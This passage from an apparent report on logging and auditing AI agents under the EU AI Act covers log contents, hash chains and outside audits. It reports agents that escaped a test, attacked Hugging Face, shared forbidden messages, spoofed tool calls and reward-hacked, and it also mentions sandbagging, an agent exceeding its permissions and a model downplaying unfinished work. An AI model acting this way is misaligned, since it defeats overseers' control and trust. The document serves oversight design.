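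That omission is realistic. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that prepared for Article 12 by installing Langfuse, an open-source tool that records the inputs, outputs, delays and costs of calls to a language model. The staff wanted the tool anyway to investigate errors that customers reported, and one of them said that "now we can trace exactly what happened". The tool recorded which customer organisation had used the system but not which person. For a hiring agent, such a log would show that an employer had accepted a score, but not whether a trained recruiter or a temporary assistant had accepted it. To fix this, the company would have to change its login and logging systems, and it might then face privacy objections.

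### The draft standard on AI logging

An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is meant to reduce this uncertainty. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage but was not finished. Its European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, has been open for comment since 28 May 2026 and is forecast to be published on 30 May 2027. That would leave vendors of hiring tools about six months before their duties begin. Following the European standard will give a vendor a presumption of compliance only after the European Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The first standard cited there under the AI Act, in October 2026, covers quality management rather than logging, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

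CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the draft that went out to vote in November 2025, gives a fair idea of what the international standard will add. It groups the triggers for logging into three types. Some arise in ordinary operation, such as software errors, unusual inputs and users' requests. Others come from automated monitoring, which might detect an attack, unwanted bias or a gradual change in the model's behaviour. The rest come from human oversight, for instance when a recruiter overrules a score. A typical entry contains a time, a source, an event code, the data itself and a severity grade. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, adds that when something fails, the log must cover what the system did next, including any retries, fallback, notice to the user and recovery. For example, if the agent could not read a CV, the vendor could see whether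 it tried again or scored the applicant without it.

The draft still lets a company select which events to log according to risk, because, according to the introduction, developers cannot fully know what matters until the system is running. The main change is that the company must explain its selection in the technical documentation and justify its criteria for logging an event, the precision of its timestamps, and any limits it sets because of storage or privacy. It must also specify what the system does if the log runs out of space, since an agent that kept running would make decisions without a record. If a vendor's log contained no model version, an inspector applying the standard could read the vendor's reason for leaving it out and judge whether it was adequate, whereas under Article 12 alone the inspector might have to argue about what the law implies.

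### What an agent's log has to contain

For a simple program that sorts applications into two piles, it may be enough to log the input, output, time and version. An agent chooses its own steps, so it can reach the same result in very different ways. Suppose two applicants each score 64. The agent read the first CV in full and found little relevant experience. With the second, the program that extracts text from the file failed halfway through, and the agent scored the text it had. A log of inputs and outputs would not show this failure, so the log must also include each *tool call* (a request by the model to run another program) and what the program returned.

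*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a detailed log format for agents that write software, and much of it would suit other agents. Each session log has an identifier, the version of the software that runs the agent, and a timeline of prompts, tool calls, results and replies. A second record names the person accountable for the work and anyone who reviewed it. The format has separate fields for the model requested and the model used, which is valuable because a vendor may ask for the "latest" version of a model and let the supplier decide which one that is. However, the model fields in the session log are optional. That would be a mistake for a hiring agent, because an unannounced change of model is one of the first things an investigator would suspect. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software for managing such records. They do not report how the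 format performed in use.

The vendor also needs to record the version of its own instructions, because adding one sentence, such as "prefer candidates with continuous employment", could change thousands of scores even if the model stayed the same.

Logs should record permissions because an agent can do damage with access that nobody meant it to use. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft specification for records of agent conversations, gives the example of an agent that has authority to read files but uses its tools to modify a live system. If the log contains only the modification, an investigator cannot tell whether the agent exceeded its authority or somebody had given it too much. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that for high-risk agents, being able to reconstruct who authorised what is a legal obligation. It adds that the AI Act prescribes the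 result but lets companies choose the technical design.

Delegation makes this harder. The hiring agent might start a second agent to check professional licences, and that agent might call a third run by another company. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) observes that no single log captures the whole decision, because the evidence is spread across several agents. To link the logs, every agent could record the same case number and the session that started it. Kainan and Hershman's format has a field for the parent session, but the field works only if the other companies use a compatible format. *Governed Auditable Decisioning* proposes a protocol for tracing decisions between agents but leaves the formal specification to future work.

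People's decisions belong in the log too. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes standard events, including approval, rejection, override, escalation and handoff. It notes that when a person edits an agent's work, software often saves only the final text. CHAP would instead record what the person changed and why. If recruiters at ten employers keep raising the scores of applicants who trained abroad, the vendor would learn from those entries that its agent misreads foreign qualifications.

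The general aim has broad agreement. More than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading developers and government safety institutes, worked on ten principles for managing agents after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The principles include traceable identity, auditability and human oversight. Unlike the Chinese rules, they cover what an agent did and under whose authority, but they are not binding. Practice is also least mature where agents from several suppliers work together, and separate logs are hardest to combine there.

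### The interaction-trace gap

A log can contain every tool call and still not show whether anyone was supervising the agent. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* calls this missing information the "interaction-trace gap". It argues that many serious failures result from people misunderstanding the system's role, handing over a task badly, failing to exercise oversight, or not noticing and repairing a misunderstanding, rather than from a single bad output. Logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors miss most of these problems, and the paper concludes that such logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and a high-risk system work together.

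It proposes a minimum record with six elements. For the hiring agent, they could look like this:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Transfers of authority | The agent passes a borderline application to a recruiter, who returns it for rescoring |
| Declared and observed role | The vendor describes the agent as an adviser, but nobody reads applications below the cut-off |
| Oversight checkpoints | A recruiter opened the application, saw the score and the CV, and confirmed the result |
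| Repair episodes | The agent misread a date, the recruiter corrected it, and the score changed |
| Grounding signals | The passages of the CV on which the agent based its score |
| Ownership of the final decision | The named manager who answers for the rejection |

The second row is probably the most useful. If the record shows that no recruiter opened any of the 300 applications below the cut-off, then in practice the agent made those 300 decisions, even though the employer may sincerely believe that it only makes recommendations. Oversight can also be nominal when a person does take part, for example when a recruiter confirms 60 rejections in two minutes, an average of two seconds each.

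The practical case for this record is stronger than the legal one. Article 12 explicitly requires a system to log the people who verified its results only for remote biometric identification, so it is difficult to argue that the article implicitly requires this of other systems. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes a more cautious argument. It accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, and relies instead on Article 14, which requires that people be able to understand a high-risk system, intervene and overrule it. If the records cannot show that a recruiter could do this, the company has little evidence of effective oversight, even if its logging is lawful. Better records would not prove that the oversight was effective, since a recruiter can open a CV without reading it.

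The evidence for the six elements is also thin. The interaction-trace paper illustrates them with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which an airline had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The chatbot's link to the correct policy would be a good example of a grounding signal, but the tribunal did not need a better log to reach its decision, because the passenger had a screenshot of the conversation. The hiring example better shows why logs are needed, since a rejected applicant has no record of what happened inside the agent.

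Some elements would be difficult to log automatically. Software can easily record who clicked "confirm" and when, but it can less easily detect that a recruiter misunderstood the score. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) suggests supplementing workflow records with evidence from employees, partly because formal records may miss unofficial uses of AI. An employer could ask its recruiters every few months how they use the scores.

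### A log entry for one rejected applicant

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides AI-assisted screening into five stages. Software extracts information from the CV, converts it into numerical form, scores it and draws up a shortlist, and a person makes the final decision. A mistake at the first stage affects every later one, so each stage needs its own log entries, linked by a shared case number. The invented entry below is for the shortlisting stage and includes the main facts from the earlier stages. It takes up well under 2 KB.

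| Field | Recorded value | Later question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2028, 10:32:07 UTC | Did the rejection come before or after an update? |
| Case number | APP-20417 | Which other entries concern this applicant? |
| Input | Digital fingerprints of the CV and the job description | Did the agent use the files that the applicant and employer supplied? |
| Agent and instructions | Agent 3.4.1, instructions 27 | Had the vendor tested this combination? |
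| Model requested | "Latest" | Did the vendor choose a fixed version? |
| Model used | Release of 12 March 2028 | Had the supplier changed the model? |
| Tool calls | Text extraction: 2 of 3 pages; licence check: completed | Did the agent have all the information? |
| Permissions | Read applications, write scores | Did the agent stay within its authority? |
| Score | 64 | How far was the applicant from passing? |
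| Cut-off | 70, set by user HR-03 on 1 March | Who chose it, and did the vendor recommend it? |
| Outcome | Not forwarded | What happened as a result of the score? |
| Human review | None | Did a person check the result? |
| Responsible person | User HR-01 | Who at the employer must answer for it? |

The tool-call field suggests that the agent never saw the third page of the CV. With a log without that field, an investigator would naturally suspect the supplier's model update two days earlier. If the same model is still available, the investigator can test the missing-page explanation by running the agent 20 times with two pages and 20 times with all three. Repeated runs are necessary because a language model may not give the same score each time. If the applicant scores at least 70 in one of the two-page runs and 18 of the three-page runs, the missing page is the likely cause. The investigator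 could then search the log for other CVs that the agent read only in part, and the employer could reconsider those applicants.

Without the exact model, instructions and CV, the test would be much less informative. Suppliers retire models about once a year, so a complaint made after twelve months may come too late to rerun the test, even if the vendor has kept everything. The AI Act does not impose a general logging duty on model suppliers, so the vendor may have to require the supplier by contract to provide the "model used" field, or choose a supplier that returns it with every answer.

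One entry cannot reveal discrimination, however complete it is. For that, the employer would have to compare the outcomes of many applications.

### Reconstructing an escape from a test environment

When OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, they left transcripts that investigators could study. Kainan and Hershman summarise OpenAI's account and an independent review by Greenblatt and colleagues. Their summary gives some idea of how much investigators can learn from such records.

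The reviewers established that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages they were not supposed to share. Investigators identified the channel as a software repository inside the company. OpenAI found that some agents had adopted goals from one another and had persisted with tasks that looked impossible. These findings required reading records from many sessions together, because neither the final state of the damaged systems nor the output of any one agent would have revealed them.

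However, the reviewers found spoofed tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. To find out what happened in those sessions, an investigator would have to compare the transcripts with records from the network, the repository or Hugging Face. Transcripts are also weaker evidence of why an agent acted than of what it did. OpenAI attributed part of the conduct to "reward hacking", in which a model pursues a high score by means its developer did not intend. OpenAI inferred this from the models' behaviour, and even a complete log of their written reasoning might not confirm it, because such reasoning does not always reflect what determined a model's actions.

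Kainan and Hershman instead conclude that a transcript is of little use unless it identifies what the session changed. They have a commercial interest, since the repository involved was a JFrog product, but their point is sound. With 1,200 agents at work, an investigator who starts from one altered file needs a quick way to find the session that changed it. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that their format is meant to identify suspect results and would not have prevented the incident.

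Neither Article 12, which covers high-risk systems on the market, nor the American frontier laws required OpenAI to keep these transcripts. Without them, the company could have reported the break-in truthfully and never learned that the agents had been in contact. To close this gap, legislators would have to extend logging requirements to internal tests of frontier models. The spoofed tool calls also suggest that at least one set of records should come from equipment the agents cannot write to.

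## Keeping logs complete, unaltered and private

Some transcripts from OpenAI's agents contained spoofed tool calls, and people can falsify logs too. Suppose the hiring agent scores an applicant 72, two points above the cut-off, but a software fault keeps her off the shortlist. She complains, and someone at the vendor changes the 72 in the log to 58. A *hash chain* can expose the change, provided someone outside the vendor holds a piece of it.

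### A chain of three records

A hash function, *H*, turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. The same record always gives the same fingerprint, and even a small change to the record gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is the *i*-th record, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) describes a system that applies this formula with SHA-256, a standard hash function. The system first writes every record in a fixed format, so that a stray space does not look like tampering. *KYA* (2026), a design for agent logs, traces the idea behind the formula to work by Bellare and Yee in 1997.

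SHA-256 is too long to work by hand, so take a toy function instead. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 31, add the applicant's score, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. If h_0 is 10 and three applicants score 64, 72 and 81, then

h_1 = (31 × 10 + 64) mod 97 = 83

h_2 = (31 × 83 + 72) mod 97 = 26

h_3 = (31 × 26 + 81) mod 97 = 14.

Now the employee changes the second score to 58:

| Record | Score in the log | Stored fingerprint | Recomputed fingerprint |
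|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 83 | 83 |
| 2 | 58 (originally 72) | 26 | 12 |
| 3 | 81 | 14 | 65 |

Anyone who recomputes the chain gets 12 where the log has 26. The employee can overwrite the 26, but then the third fingerprint is wrong as well, and so is every later one. (The toy function has only 97 possible fingerprints, so a score of 169 would pass for 72. SHA-256 has about 10^77, and nobody has published two inputs that share one.)

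### What a valid chain can hide

A computer can recalculate a million fingerprints in seconds, so an employee who controls the whole log can replace 26 and 14 with 12 and 65 and hand over a chain that passes every check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, acknowledges that a complete rewrite can be detected only by comparing the log with a fingerprint held elsewhere. The vendor could also keep two valid versions of the log and show one to the employer and the other to the regulator.

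Deleting the newest records is easier still, because the shorter chain remains valid. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 records at ten positions. Checking the chain alone caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, but missed both changes to the last record. The newest records can also be lost by accident. Shaw set a database to confirm each record before it had safely reached the disk, then crashed it in five test runs. The records of seven decisions that users had already received disappeared, but every chain still verified.

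A hash chain also doesn't help if the record was false or incomplete when the system wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a *harness*, the program that runs an agent and carries out its tool calls. They made the harness omit one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. They also found that an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. SWE-agent rejects certain replies from the model and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

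Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record when checking for alterations. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and had three people read each one. A majority of the readers noticed the alteration in 37% of the records. Of three AI models, the one that flagged the most records caught 85% of the altered ones but also flagged 42% of the unaltered ones.

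### Depositing fingerprints with an outsider

If the vendor sends its latest fingerprint to an outside party every evening, it can no longer rewrite that day's records unnoticed. In this example, the outside party would hold 14, but the rewritten chain would end in 65. The outside party does not need to see any applicant's data to keep the fingerprint.

The depositary has to be separate from whoever keeps the log. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory system for agents, stores a copy of its latest fingerprint in another file on the same machine, which helps against accidents but not against tampering by whoever runs the machine. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when an organisation keeps its own append-only log, outsiders still have to trust that organisation. It mentions trusted timestamping services, public transparency logs and blockchains as alternatives.

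Bindschaedler and colleagues combined records into batches and put one fingerprint per batch on a public blockchain. At the fees they assumed, depositing 100,000 records in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. For the hiring vendor's 2.6 million events a year, that comes to about $60 on the secondary network or $179,000 on the main one. The vendor's agent logs an event every 12 seconds on average, so a batch would take about 20 minutes to fill, and until then someone could change the newest records without leaving a trace.

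They argue for a blockchain because two firms in a dispute then don't need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. A law can name a trusted depositary, such as a regulator or an accredited timestamping service, so legislators have little reason to require a blockchain. If the vendor loses the log, nobody can recover it from the fingerprint, which proves only that a log existed.

### Recording where every action must pass

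Outside deposits do not reveal actions that never reached the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a firm whose agent sends documents by email. The agent's log for March is signed and chained, passes verification, and contains three external emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing message has to pass through, recorded four. An auditor who had only the agent's log would not learn of the fourth. Even with both records, the auditor cannot be sure the agent sent it, because a person might have used the same account.

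Zhao proves a general version of this point. A company's own log cannot prove a claim such as "a person approves every external email", however many good entries it contains, because the log would look the same if the company had left out a bad one. Proving the claim requires a record that the company does not write, although one authenticated violation can be enough to disprove it.

For the hiring agent, that record might come from the employer's recruitment software, if all applications and rejections pass through it. If the software recorded 650 applications and the agent's log contains 641, the employer knows that nine are missing from the log.

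Dai and colleagues tested a more thorough version. They recorded all traffic between the harness and the model and every program the harness started, then compared these records with the harness's own log. Using rules fixed in advance, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Recording the programs mattered because the traffic could also contain false information. When they made a harness tell the model that a failed test had passed, and log it as passed, the traffic record contained the same false result, but the record of programs still showed that the test had failed.

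#### When the recorder breaks down

A recording point can fail, so someone has to decide whether the agent may continue without it. In the system Shaw tested, the agent must request permission before each tool call, and the system saves its decision before answering. Shaw crashed, froze, disconnected or overloaded parts of the system across 70 runs and 155,946 requests, and found no returned decision missing from the log. The log also contained decisions that reached the agent too late to use, so an auditor cannot assume that every approved action took place.

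Saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision. On one laptop, the system handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second for a single customer. That is plenty for screening CVs but may not be enough for a bank checking card payments.

If the system gives no answer, the operator's settings determine whether the agent goes ahead. The strict setting requires it to stop, while the default lets it continue and leave a marker that the action ran without a decision. A law that only requires logging leaves this choice to the company. Stopping is probably right for a hiring agent, since a shortlist can wait an hour, but a hospital might reasonably accept a gap in its log to avoid interrupting treatment.

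#### Estimating the missing actions

Sometimes there is no single point that every action must pass. An auditor may still be able to estimate how many actions every log missed, using a method that biologists developed to count animals. If one log has n₁ actions, another has n₂, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

If two logs record 90 and 80 actions and 72 of these appear in both, the estimated total number of actions is N ≈ 90 × 80 / 72 = 100. Together the logs contain 98 different actions, so about two are missing from both.

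The formula assumes that the two logs lose records independently. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a refined version on a system whose logging components he repeatedly shut down. He combined two activity logs with a record of what the agents had changed. The 95% range contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs, excluding 23 with technical faults. With only the two activity logs, which had failed in the same outages, an estimate of this kind succeeded in 10 of the 277 runs. In a simulation where the logs were more likely to lose certain kinds of action, the success rate fell to 19%, and nothing in the results showed that the estimates were unreliable. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a low one is weak reassurance unless the auditor has also checked how the logs could fail together.

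### Article 12 and grades of evidence

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it does not require the logs to be cryptographically tamper-evident. Read literally, it would let a vendor keep its log in an ordinary database that any administrator can edit. Article 15 does require cybersecurity, but its wording concerns attacks by unauthorised third parties, which does not describe a vendor editing its own records. A draft internet standard for agent identity requires tamper-evident audit records, but Zhao points out that such drafts create no legal duty.

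Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading audit evidence by who could falsify it without detection:

| Grade | Evidence | Who could still falsify it undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent, or anyone who controls it |
| 1 | Logs that the company controls | The company or its hosting firm |
| 2 | Signed records with fingerprints witnessed outside | A company that invents a record before depositing its fingerprint |
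| 3 | Records from hardware that proves which program produced them | Someone who breaks the hardware's own security |

An audit gets the grade of the weakest record its conclusion depends on. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a minimum grade of 2 for high-risk systems and 3 for safety-critical ones, though they call these levels provisional and have not tested them on real audits.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) grades logs by technique instead: none, append-only, hash-chained, or signed. A harness that signed sentences it had invented would get the top grade on that scale. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale is more useful to a regulator, who mainly needs to know who could have falsified the log. Requiring grade 2 for high-risk systems looks affordable, since the hiring vendor's deposits might cost $60 a year plus some engineering time. Grade 3 needs special hardware, which would be hard to justify for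 a 40-person firm.

A record can have a high grade and still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a survey of public web addresses in which the measuring software cut off 74 responses at its size limit. The fingerprints were correct, but they covered only the first part of each of those responses. A log of the hiring agent's work could have the same fault if the agent had read only two pages of a three-page CV. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state separately whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what it excluded.

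### What logs reveal about people and companies

The more a log contains, the more useful it is to an investigator and the more damage a leak can do. *KYA* stores full prompts, responses and tool calls, including the exact database query an agent tried to run. In hiring, such a log would include any illness an applicant mentions in a CV, as well as the vendor's instructions to the model, which the vendor may regard as a trade secret. A law firm's agent log could contain privileged communications with clients, which a court cannot normally make the firm disclose.

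**Data minimisation** means recording only what a stated purpose requires, but nobody can foresee every question a log may be needed to answer. Zhao notes that the draft internet standard's minimum fields include the action an agent requested but omit details such as the recipient. A log kept to that minimum would show that the agent sent an email but not whether it went to the client or a newspaper.

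**Separate storage** keeps the sensitive content apart from the metadata, such as times, version numbers and outcomes. The chain covers the metadata and a fingerprint of the content, so a company can delete the content without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* deletes the content when the retention period ends and records the deletion in the chain. After the deletion, an investigator can still prove that the agent rejected an application at 10:32, but can no longer read the CV to see whether the rejection was reasonable.

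If the fingerprint covers only a whole-number score between 0 and 100, anyone can compute the fingerprints of all 101 possible scores and find the match, so the system should add a secret random value to the score before computing the fingerprint. It is uncertain whether destroying the content satisfies European data protection law. Bindschaedler and colleagues say it depends partly on whether someone can link the remaining metadata to a person, which would be easy if the metadata included a case number.

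Encryption can limit who reads log content before it is deleted. In the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, each record has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. The auditor then cannot search the other 997 records for similar cases, though good metadata partly makes up for this. In one of the team's simulated incidents, a text search for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by labelled field returned only the relevant record.

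**Time-limited access** lets an investigator read the content for a fixed period, such as 30 days. It reduces the risk from stolen passwords and forgotten accounts, but the investigator may be unable to recheck a finding if new evidence turns up after access ends. The limit also works only if the investigator reads the records on a computer that someone else controls, because someone who has copied the files and the decryption key can keep reading them.

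**Privacy-preserving analysis** shows investigators patterns instead of individual records. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes one such system, Clio, which is used to study conversations with the AI assistant Claude. One model summarises each conversation without personal details. Clio then groups similar conversations and discards groups below a minimum size, such as 50 conversations. Another model checks the summaries for private information. These safeguards can fail, and *CLIOPATRA* studies how to extract private information from such summaries.

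Grouped data can answer broad questions well. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) found that Clio's groups gave similar results to individual conversations on questions such as how much different occupations use AI. But if the hiring agent rejected all 40 applicants with a particular foreign nursing qualification, a minimum group size of 50 would remove the cases an investigator needed to find.

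A sensible vendor would combine these measures. It could look for trends in grouped data and keep encrypted content for as long as applicants can realistically bring a complaint, even if that is longer than the six-month legal minimum. It could keep the metadata for longer still.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers can keep a copy of every request. Dai and colleagues obtained a model supplier's copies of 708 calls and found that each matched their own record exactly. The match was good evidence because they could not have altered the supplier's copies. Once a developer publishes a model for download, it no longer sees how others use it, so it has no copies to compare. Whoever runs the model could then rewrite both the log and any second record, which makes depositing fingerprints elsewhere more important.

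Making the developer log events it cannot see would be pointless. EU law largely avoids this problem because, as Punzi and colleagues explain, the firm that builds a high-risk system is responsible for its compliance even when another company made the model. The hiring vendor must therefore build in logging whether it rents its model or downloads one. If it installs the agent on an employer's computers, the employer must keep the logs. This division also makes practical sense because, as Kainan and Hershman observe, a model's developer does not choose the tools or passwords an agent receives in someone else's system. The firm that does choose them can better record how the agent uses them.

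Downloading the model also has some advantages for an investigator. The vendor can log a fingerprint of the model file, which identifies the model more reliably than a supplier's version name. The vendor can also keep the file for years and rerun a disputed application after a supplier would have retired the model.

A duty on deployers works only for organisations that a regulator can find. The AI Act does not treat someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer, and a criminal who downloads a model can switch the logging off. Hosting companies could record some of this use. A company that runs downloadable models as a service sees its customers' requests, so it could keep the second record that the developer cannot. A company that only rents out computers would usually see that a machine was busy, but not what an agent was doing on it.

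## Audit access: what outside examiners may see and test

A complete, unaltered log helps outside examiners only if they can read it. Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments of frontier AI at the end of 2025 and found that most evaluators could see little more than a customer could. By October 2026, one evaluator had begun examining Anthropic with access close to an employee's. The EU's Code of Practice and the Illinois audit law provide for access between these two levels, but both leave the developer considerable say over how much.

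### From public use to staff interviews

| Access | What an examiner can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | How the product on sale answers ordinary and hostile requests | Unreleased models; whether the model or a filter produced a refusal |
| Programming interface (API) | Results of thousands of automated tests at known settings | Why the model answered as it did |
| Visible reasoning | Plans or suspicions that the final answer omits | Anything the model did not write down |
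| Versions with fewer safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards | How hard the safeguards are to get round |
| Model internals | Signs that the model is holding back; abilities that further training brings out | What the company knew and how it uses the model |
| Internal documents and logs | Whether the company ran the tests it reports and followed its own rules | Whatever nobody recorded or the company withheld |
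| Staff interviews | How people make decisions in practice | What staff do not know or will not say |

Safeguards can make a test result misleading. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions about making a dangerous virus, but refuses to answer 90 of them and gets 7 of the other 10 right. Its score of 7% looks reassuring, but a criminal who found a way around the refusals could get 70 correct answers. Examiners therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. They also need the version on sale, to test how well its refusals work.

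Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers may hide it from customers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found this reasoning useful when it examined Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), in its reasoning the model often explained away unfinished work, for example by calling a problem "unlikely to affect core functionality". Someone who saw only the finished work could have missed this.

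An examiner with access to a model's internals (its weights and the numbers it computes while answering) can look for *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The examiner can also train the model a little further to see whether it has an ability it did not display. METR complained that Anthropic had not used such training when testing how well Opus 4.6 could disguise its reasoning.

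An examiner needs release checklists, meeting minutes, incident reports and records of computing use to check the developer's own conduct. If the computing records show enough computation for three large training runs and the company has mentioned only two, the examiner can ask about the third. Staff may also describe an objection that the minutes omit and explain why the release went ahead anyway.

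Deeper access is not always more useful. If a rejected applicant complained about the CV-screening agent, an examiner would probably learn more from reading the vendor's logs and talking to the recruiter than from examining the supplier's model weights.

### Abstraction errors

An examiner can correctly assess everything they examine and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, which means treating a part of something, or a simplified picture of it, as if it were the whole. They describe four ways it happens.

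*Portfolio blindness* comes from auditing only a company's most visible or best-behaved system. A developer might have a well-guarded public assistant and an internal research model with fewer safeguards and wide permissions on the company's computers. Even an accurate audit of the assistant would miss the greater danger from the internal model.

*Configuration drift* means that the system changes after the test. The hiring vendor's agent might pass a bias test in March, and then in April the vendor might add a tool that searches applicants' social media. The underlying model is the same, but the March result no longer applies to the system employers are using.

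*Non-compositional safety* refers to the familiar problem that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. The hiring tools that discriminate only in combination are one example. Another would be a model that refuses to write a complete attack program but will write six innocent-looking pieces, which an agent then joins together. Judging a system by its parts can also overstate the risk, because good controls can keep a worrying model fairly safe in use.

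A *boundary mismatch* occurs when the examiner checks a system's public access point but overlooks a less secure one. A developer may protect its API with passwords, usage limits and monitoring while storing its weights on poorly guarded servers. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards the examiner had tested. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier companies have had intellectual property from their AI research stolen.

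They conclude that auditors should judge the company as a whole. This is persuasive for catastrophic risks, because one overlooked model could cause more harm than all the models the auditor checked. It matters less for a 40-person vendor with a single product, because an auditor who examined the agent, its settings and its updates would already have examined most of the company.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

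Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels for audits, from 1 to 4. The levels indicate confidence in an audit's conclusions, not the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, visible reasoning, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Most of what the company states |
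| 2, moderate | Months; some view of internals, samples of logs, computing records, interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of results; practice that departs from policy | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3, high | Several years; all models' internals, all relevant records and staff, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
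| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, evidence from the hardware itself, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has a wholly new way round the checks or an unknown attack on well-studied cryptography |

A level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A level 2 auditor might also reproduce the company's own tests and confirm that the company followed its release procedure. The proposal recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

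The upper two levels are not yet feasible, mainly because an auditor would have to establish that the company had left nothing out. One way to do this is to account for all its computing power, which is technically difficult, and small gaps matter. Suppose a company has 500,000 chips that each perform 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and its records leave 2% of them unexplained. In 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds), those 10,000 chips could perform

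10^4 × (5 × 10^14) × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 4.3 × 10^25 operations.

That is more than four times the amount at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

Level 4 would also require chips that can prove what they have run, software mathematically proven to record this correctly, and physical tests that destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Level 3 also faces organisational obstacles because it requires several accredited auditors and an oversight body that reads their unredacted reports. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

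### Who chooses the sample

An auditor at level 2 works largely from samples. Suppose the CV-screening agent handled 130,000 applications last year and scored 130 of them, or 0.1%, after reading only part of the CV. If the auditor reads 3,000 records chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of these faults is

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95.

As a rule of thumb, an auditor who recognises every fault needs about 3/*p* records for a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs at rate *p*. For a fault that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 records, that is about 3,000 records. If the auditor notices only half of the faults, the chance with 3,000 records falls to 1 − 0.9995^3000 ≈ 0.78, and it takes about 6,000 records to get back to 95%.

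If examiners find no violations, this suggests that the violation rate is probably below 0.1%, but a developer that handles a billion requests a day could still have hundreds of thousands of violations daily.

The calculation assumes that every record is equally likely to be sampled, so it fails if the vendor chooses the records. A vendor that knows which applications went wrong can leave them out, making the chance of finding one zero whether the auditor reads 3,000 records or 100,000. Even an honest vendor can bias the sample. It might send records from its newest customers because they are easiest to export. If those customers upload tidier files and their fault rate is 0.01%, the chance of finding a fault in 3,000 records is only 1 − 0.9999^3000 ≈ 0.26.

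The auditor should get a numbered list of all the records, independently draw a random sample of the numbers, and ask for those records. An outsider should already hold the log's cryptographic fingerprint before the sample is drawn. The EU Code requires random samples from a developer's tests, but it lets the developer draw them.

### Outside reviews in practice

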